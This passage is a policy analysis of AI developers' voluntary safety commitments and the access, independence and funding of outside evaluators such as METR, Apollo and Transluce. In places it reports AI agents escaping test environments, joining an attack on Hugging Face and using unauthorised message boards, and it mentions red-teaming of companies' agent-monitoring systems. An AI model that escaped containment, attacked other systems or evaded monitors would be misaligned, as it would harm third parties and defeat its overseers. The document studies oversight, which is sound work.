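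All four programmes limit what outsiders can learn about individual participants, so secrecy can't explain why some did much better than others. Automated Indicator Sharing differs from INPO and aviation reporting mainly because its participants lose almost nothing if they don't contribute. In aviation, a pilot who doesn't file a report can't claim the waiver, and under INPO, a utility with a poor review pays more for insurance.

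Four programmes are too few to prove this. They also require very different things of participants. A pilot can describe a mistake in an hour, while a utility has to let a team of experts watch its staff at work. The Bank's exercises recruited important firms without a clear penalty for declining, perhaps because the firms had to reveal little in public.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

AI developers bear some of the consequences of one another's incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, campaign groups sued five developers together, but California's Attorney General sued only OpenAI. AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act to make each of them pay for the others' accidents. They also compete for the same customers, so one developer can gain when another's reputation suffers, whereas nuclear utilities mostly served separate areas when they founded INPO.

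Developers have little protection when they report problems. California used OpenAI's admission that it had repeatedly lost control of its agents as part of its case against the company. A pilot in a similar position could have used NASA's reporting system if the mistakes were unintentional and caused no accident. Developers would probably report more near misses to a neutral body that couldn't punish them, but such a safe harbour would need careful exclusions. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify under aviation's rules because it harmed another company.

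Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but very few leading AI developers. A report that 700 agents had joined an attack would identify the company to anyone who followed the news. Even the Bank's method of publishing combined results works less well with five participants than with 50, because each participant could subtract its own figures and learn a lot about the other four.

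The small number of developers makes an AI version of INPO practical. If INPO can inspect the plants of 22 utilities, a similar body could inspect five or ten developers. It could also borrow staff from them to ease the shortage of qualified evaluators. But an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see the secrets that a competitor wants, and a promise not to use them would be hard to enforce after the engineer returned to OpenAI. Antitrust law might also get in the way.

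Pressure from insurers and regulators is the condition that AI developers are furthest from meeting. US reactor owners need both insurance and a licence, and the NRC can act against a plant regardless of INPO's assessment. No US agency licenses AI models in this way, and a developer can release a model without insurance against damage it might cause. An AI institute modelled on INPO would therefore start without the two outside pressures that make it risky for a utility to ignore a bad review.

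The Bank's exercises would be easier to copy, because they don't require a licence or a new law. A government institute could ask every leading developer how it would respond if its agents started attacking other companies' systems, then compare the answers. It might find, for instance, that each developer expects its cloud provider to shut the agents down, but that the provider would wait for the developer to ask.

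## How AI developers have kept voluntary promises since 2023

The leading AI developers have promised governments several times since 2023 that outsiders will test or audit their models. Unlike INPO's members, they had no insurer or licensing agency pressing them to follow through, so their record is good evidence of what developers do when refusing outside scrutiny has few consequences.

The record is hard to judge because many of the promises are vague. If a developer promises to have outside experts test every major model before release, releasing one without that testing breaks the promise. But nothing a developer did would clearly break a promise only to value outside expertise, so that promise isn't a commitment. The public also can't tell whether a developer has kept a promise to give a government early access if both keep the arrangement secret.

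Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use the same practices in countries with different laws. That is a good reason for a promise to leave the method open, but the promise can still specify the result. For example, a company could promise outside experts four weeks of access to every major model and still choose the experts and the tests.

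### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues. Four of the eight concern outsiders directly:

- Companies would have their models red-teamed, drawing on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope".
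- They would "work toward" sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments.
- They would offer bounties or prizes to people who reported weaknesses in their systems.
- They would publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety evaluations.

The promise to use independent experts is a real commitment, since a major release without them would break it, but it applies only to some models. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could release a cheaper, slightly weaker model without involving independent experts. The text also set no minimum number of testers, testing time or level of access, so a company and its critics could disagree about whether one biologist testing for an afternoon was enough.

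The promise to "work toward" sharing information is almost impossible to break, because a company can claim to be doing so after holding one meeting about it.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Several had not signed the White House promises, including xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. The eight commitments aimed for better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency towards outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum regards the core of the commitments as safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will recognise and handle severe risks.

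Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the company decides what the framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic's framework 90% for its plans to share test results with the public, governments and its own board. It gives only 50% for replication by third parties, because Anthropic planned to publish material about its tests but did not require outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic also promised in the framework to "solicit input from external experts", which it could do by asking a few for comments. A company can therefore keep the Seoul promise in full by publishing a framework that commits it to very little outside testing.

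### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that quote the original text, such as whether the company used outside red teams. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

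The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average slightly overstates how well the companies kept their promises, because half of them made no models that produce images or audio but still received full marks for promising to label such material.

Companies did worse on the commitments that involve outsiders. The average was 35% for red teaming and 34% for rewarding people who report weaknesses, and eight companies scored zero on the latter. The individual indicators are more informative than the averages:

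| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Have outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Red-team its models itself | 7 |
| Publish its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover all the listed risks when red teaming | 2 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also advertising. Fewer than a third published safety evaluations.

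A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that eight companies broke their promise on outside testing. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Taken literally, the table would mean that nine of these companies never red-teamed their own models, which is hard to believe. Some of them probably did the work and didn't write about it. Wang and colleagues accept this possibility, but think it fair to judge public promises by public evidence. That seems right for deciding how much trust a company has earned, but a lack of public evidence is a weaker basis for accusing one of breaking its word.

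The scoring was also difficult. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. If they had scored at random, they would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. For example, nobody can say for certain whether a company "protects children". Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

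At least one score is inconsistent. The average for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) is 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another, because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table of results. This hardly affects the findings on outside testing, but small differences between companies' scores deserve little weight.

The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, because they also reflect which companies joined. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the others 41%. The White House promises seem to have attracted the better performers first, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Score comparisons for Responsible Care have the same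 problem, although there chemical companies with a lot to hide may have joined to deflect scrutiny.

Wang and colleagues propose that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done to keep it and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken. The page makes it easier to check whether the company is keeping its commitments, though Anthropic decides which actions count.

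Later evidence suggests that most testing is still internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model and its tests. Of the 519 evaluations it could trace, 68% were internal. Brundage and colleagues found that many cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that by some analyses the quality of reporting has declined. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went well beyond their 2023 promises when they gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and, according to GovAI, let METR publish the report without needing their approval.

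### Early access for the British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it direct access to their models for risk assessment. Wang and colleagues gave the two companies points for sharing information with governments because of these agreements. At the end of 2024, they found no comparable public evidence for the other 14 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which had promised 17 months earlier to work toward sharing such information.

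Testers also lacked the versions of the models they most needed. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, quoted in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK institute asked for a helpful-only version of each model and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and retrain the model. But *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that governments and other outsiders mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get other versions. Such tests can't show how dangerous a model would be if someone got around its safeguards.

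Access has since improved in some cases. For example, the UK institute was running OpenAI and Anthropic models with their hacking filters off when its agents attacked outside targets in 2026. But testers still have little time. Anthropic's outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS on models that can tell when someone is testing them, says that METR, Apollo Research and the US institute lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

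Neither the White House commitments nor the institutes' published requests set a minimum access period that developers have accepted, so a developer that gives an institute only a week of access breaks no promise. Readers may also be unable to tell which developers were least helpful. The UK institute published its early findings on four leading models without naming them. This may have made it easier for developers to take part, but it also meant that the quality of access a developer gave did not affect how much public credit it received.

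### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. He had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The draft asked for access 90 days before release. After industry complaints, the final order reduced this to 30 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports.

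Thirty days is still reasonable by the standards of the field. It contains about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. But *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the period as "up to 30 days", so it could be shorter. The longer period would have mattered most for new dangers, which require new tests.

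Receiving the invitation didn't commit developers to taking part, so declining breaks no promise. Agencies also can't retaliate by blocking a release, because the order rules out any requirement for a licence or advance approval. Developers are therefore free to choose whether to take part, at least on paper.

The law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it sets up lasting procedures. Officials had 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' abilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models the review covers. A later president or Congress could make the same review compulsory without having to design a new one. Developers may also find it awkward to refuse an intelligence agency that has just classified their model as unusually powerful,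 especially if they sell to the government. Nobody has announced a penalty for refusing, so it's unclear how much pressure this puts on them.

The government did not publish the framework that sets out how the review works. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The groups included the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen. They accepted that parts might need to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and procedures. They argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it before writing laws on the subject.

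Another group, Protect Democracy, filed a records request and sued. The government responded with 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) stresses in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, regards the framework as secret regulation, despite the order's assurances.

Without the full text, outsiders can't settle whether Marcus is right or judge the developers. A company may have agreed to detailed terms under the framework and kept them all, or it may have sent a model two days before launch. EPA's nanomaterials programme at least published a list of participants, so anyone could see that only 29 had joined. Classification makes sense for a test that would teach people how to attack a power grid, but it's harder to see why the number of days each developer allowed for testing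 should be secret.

### The White House Accord

The next set of promises followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later lists replace with SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

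1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
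4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord improves on the 2023 promises by covering training, when the Hugging Face agents' habit of using unauthorised message boards first appeared, and by making someone responsible for fixing what testers find. In 2023 the companies promised to have outsiders test their models, but that promise did not require them to act on the results.

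The accord has no penalties and originally had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, considers this too vague to do much more than keep that option open. The EPA made a stronger threat to the makers of high-volume chemicals, who could keep their products out of a planned rule by signing up. An AI developer that keeps to the accord gets no exemption from any future law.

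Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to press reports summarised in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang and government officials helped shape it. Companies that draft their own promises will naturally choose ones they can keep. Zuckerberg defended the text as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it a start. They have a point, since a stricter text might have had fewer signatures, but not all of the industry signed even this mild version.

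Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. At the end of 2024, they were the only two members of the Frontier Model Forum for which Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of outside red teaming. This may be a coincidence, and both companies scored well overall. Reporters noticed within two days that the two companies had not signed, as expected in an industry with so few leading companies.

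A company that declines to sign hasn't broken a promise. If it declines because it doesn't intend to hire an auditor, it is more honest than a company that signs without intending to hire one. The number of signatories is therefore not very informative until it's clear what they have done.

### The December deadlines

In October the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates for the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

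| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

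The pledges remain voluntary. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House described them as things the companies "will aim" to do. On a literal reading of that wording, a company that tries to hire an auditor and fails has still kept its pledge.

The deadline for hiring an auditor is easier to check than almost anything the companies promised in 2023, partly because it requires so little of them. On January 1, 2027, reporters can ask each of the six companies whether it has an auditor and, if so, which one.

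### An auditor who has seen nothing

It is unclear whether a developer has kept its promise if it signs a contract with an audit firm on December 30 but, by New Year, the firm has not seen a model, read a document or spoken to an employee.

The developer has hired an auditor, as it promised in December, but it has not yet kept its September promise to have an outsider assess whether its controls work. If it announces in January that it has met its commitments on external auditing, it will be passing off the easier promise as the harder one.

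The developer can reasonably reply that every audit starts with a contract. An auditor needs time to recruit staff, agree on secure access and decide what to examine. Brundage and colleagues expect even the most limited kind of audit to take from weeks to a few months, so nobody could have finished one between December 3 and December 31. Auditors also have little to audit against yet, because the companies have until January 31 to adopt their minimum standards. An auditor who starts early could at least point out any draft standard that is too vague to test.

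This reply justifies not having finished the audit in January, but not delaying it indefinitely. The company has deadlines for hiring the auditor but none for the audit itself. A developer could keep its auditor waiting for access until 2028 without clearly breaking the September promise. A similar gap let chemical companies sponsor their products and then deliver the safety data years late.

Outsiders would learn more from the contract than from its announcement. A serious contract would state which models and records the auditor may see, which standard applies, when the first report is due and who receives it. It would also prevent the company from suppressing an unfavourable conclusion. If a company publishes these terms, outsiders will know what would count as a breach. Given how long a limited audit takes, it would be fair to expect a first report by the summer of 2027. If the auditor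 had still seen nothing by then, the company would not have kept its promise in substance.

Hardly any commercial AI auditors existed at the end of 2025, and six large companies now want to hire one in the same month. Some will probably turn to evaluators they already work with. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have separate agreements with outside evaluators. This could be better than hiring a large accounting firm with no experience of AI, since the evaluators already know the company. But if a developer just gives an existing tester a new title, the accord won't help outsiders find out anything more.

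### What developers do with the findings

An audit or evaluation protects people only if somebody acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies act on these assessments.

Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. The researchers kept the 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Because the last criterion draws on those frameworks, a company can't easily object that the researchers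 imposed an outside standard. Of the 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding.

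An evaluator might report that a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the company then adds a filter, the study counts this as a response only when the company says the report prompted it. A statement that the company takes biological risks seriously doesn't count, which seems fair.

The study's main limit is that it leaves out private fixes, so the figure of 86% doesn't mean that developers ignored 86% of serious findings. Private fixes may be common. A company may not want to advertise a weakness that attackers could still exploit in older versions of a model, and its lawyers may not want it to admit in writing that an outsider found a dangerous fault. Some companies may also have learned of findings before publication and fixed the problems before anyone could read about them.

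The study found adequate public responses to 25 of the 179 serious findings, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the other 154 were fixed privately. If developers dealt properly with 80% of all the findings, or about 143, they must have fixed 118 of those 154 without a public explanation that met the study's criteria. If they privately fixed half of the 154, they left 77 findings, or 43% of the total, without an adequate response.

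Casper and colleagues found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This is a criticism of the companies' openness more than of their engineering. Developers could address much of it with little effort by announcing fixes once disclosure is safe and letting an evaluator confirm them.

Most of the findings date from before the accord, and the earlier promises about outside testing did not require companies to publish a response to each finding. So a company could have kept its promise to bring in outside testers and still appear among the 154. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems auditors identify. If the committees published a list of findings and responses, anyone could repeat the Belfer count for the six signatories and see whether the share without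 an adequate response had fallen.

Companies faced little outside pressure to respond. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

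## Evaluators inside the companies: access, independence and payment

The White House Accord commits developers to using an outside auditor but doesn't settle how much the auditor may see. Earlier in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both made a more demanding promise, to embed evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Six people from METR have since started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November.

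An evaluator who works inside a company comes to rely on it for a desk, a laptop and future invitations, so better access can reduce the evaluator's independence.

### Four tests of independence

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the company under assessment can't influence its conclusions. Four questions expose most of that influence:

- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope, meaning what the evaluator may examine?
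- Who controls publication?

Evaluators are often independent in one respect but not in another. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI limited METR to seven questions and could redact the report. Financial auditors have a different weakness, because the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. But the company doesn't write the accounting rules, and its shareholders can read the auditors' conclusions.

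Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a narrower definition, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Few embedded evaluators could fully avoid operational dependence. As long as taking part is voluntary, the developer can end the arrangement, which gives it some influence over everything the evaluator does.

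### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic gave the METR team company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in more detail. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic considers architecture dangerous to leak and seldom relevant to risk, and evaluators also work with competitors. Staff can share architecture details with explicit approval if they turn out to matter.

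The six also have to keep their work separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means METR can't easily ask its other experts to check the team's reasoning.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove information in categories set in advance, but they may say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's.

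METR does fairly well on scope and publication under these terms. The main weakness is that Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into a protected category. If Anthropic stretched a category to cover an embarrassing fact, METR could complain about the redaction but couldn't reveal the fact, so readers would have to guess how serious it was.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks and the banks can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected to the comparison in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms answer some of Gyges's other doubts about the plan, but not this objection.

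Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and safeguards, but it fails the payment test because Anthropic pays it directly. Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in this area over five years, so a finding that damaged Anthropic could also damage their joint business.

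Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It would prefer the money to come from a fund with several contributors or from government, but neither source exists yet. It is discussing with METR and other non-profits whether these groups could pay for some embedded work themselves. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so METR can probably afford to, but few other evaluators could.

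### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI calls its evaluators embedded assessors and has given each a separate subject. The following table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI lets it use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | At first, selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers who can give context |
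| Goodfire | What happens inside models, in order to monitor and debug training | The internals of models, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

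Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If an engineer mentioned that the monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report that. If there were no logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that it had asked and not received it. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company control over undocumented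 evidence.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, and it will report which requests OpenAI turned down. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

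Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These terms are better than the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, which required written approval before publication. But the ban covers the models that outsiders have no other way to study. If Transluce found the tendencies behind the Hugging Face attack in an internal model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

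OpenAI selected the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it, which gives METR more freedom than it had in the Hugging Face investigation. The two have also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring system again.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to classify. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire also publishes some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

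Goodfire also has ties to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Neither tie shows that Goodfire would bias its findings, and the announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over it. But its work at OpenAI is better described as outside expertise than as an audit, because it mainly advises the company rather than giving a verdict to anyone else. OpenAI could reasonably count this as safety work, but shouldn't count it towards the accord's promise of an independent auditor.

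### Altman's pledge and the critics

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. This is strong evidence because Transluce helped negotiate the terms and has good reason to preserve its relationship with OpenAI.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might see staff discussing a problem that nobody thought to mention in an interview. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

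OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, added that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Each of these replies helps to justify a limited pilot. A company that has never had outsiders working in its offices may sensibly start with six weeks and a short list of names, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. But the replies don't justify falling short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI could give someone an employee's access without an industry standard, since it already knows what its employees can see. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.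 He thinks OpenAI's claim about the accord is plausible, and he is glad that it did this much when nobody was forcing it to. It seems fair to conclude that OpenAI has improved on its earlier practice but has not yet done what Altman promised.

The restrictions on conversation matter more because OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. The accusation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and a developer has to be able to act against staff who give away trade secrets. But other employees will notice that talking to an evaluator can get them fired, and they are likely to say less, even in approved interviews, unless the company tells them in writing what they may discuss. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues therefore helps, although a written list of protected topics would be safer for employees.

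### What deeper access has uncovered

Outside evaluators have already found faults that they could hardly have found without access to the companies. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI and published the results in October. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

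Access to private documents has also changed evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and gives some reviewers a fuller version. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely framed to reveal much about the risk.

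In its October review of another section, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do rather than to good safeguards. The private version contained examples of worrying behaviour and showed how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged some risks to be higher, and the monitoring weaker, than public information suggested. It asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items.

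Anthropic had the right to block that review or cut any part of it, because METR had agreed to do it under older terms. Anthropic made no cuts, and METR reports that the company's comments did not change any of the review's conclusions. One case doesn't prove much, but it shows that a developer with a veto won't necessarily use it on an unflattering report.

SecureBio's review of the February report was more favorable. The group received the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons.

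### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The largest product of this access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models.

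METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

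Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models alone, because some of the fastest progress was in models that Anthropic had not released. The access also showed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August the company had written that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the private indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early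 warning threshold.

The assessment is weaker on scope and publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than it has under the October terms. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss, but readers largely cannot check how the evidence supports the conclusions.

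METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a developer that can cancel part of an assessment after seeing where the work is heading controls its scope, and a redaction table cannot correct that. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

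Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR states that, except where noted in the text, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment went deeper into one company's research methods, which are valuable to competitors, and redactions removed much more of its evidence. Deeper access may well continue to lead to more redactions, because the evidence that best explains how fast a company is moving would also help others catch up.

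Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also suggests that Congress demand the full version. Giving a public authority a confidential copy would address much of the problem, because somebody with no stake in Anthropic could check whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions without revealing anything to competitors.

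### The conditions evaluators have asked for

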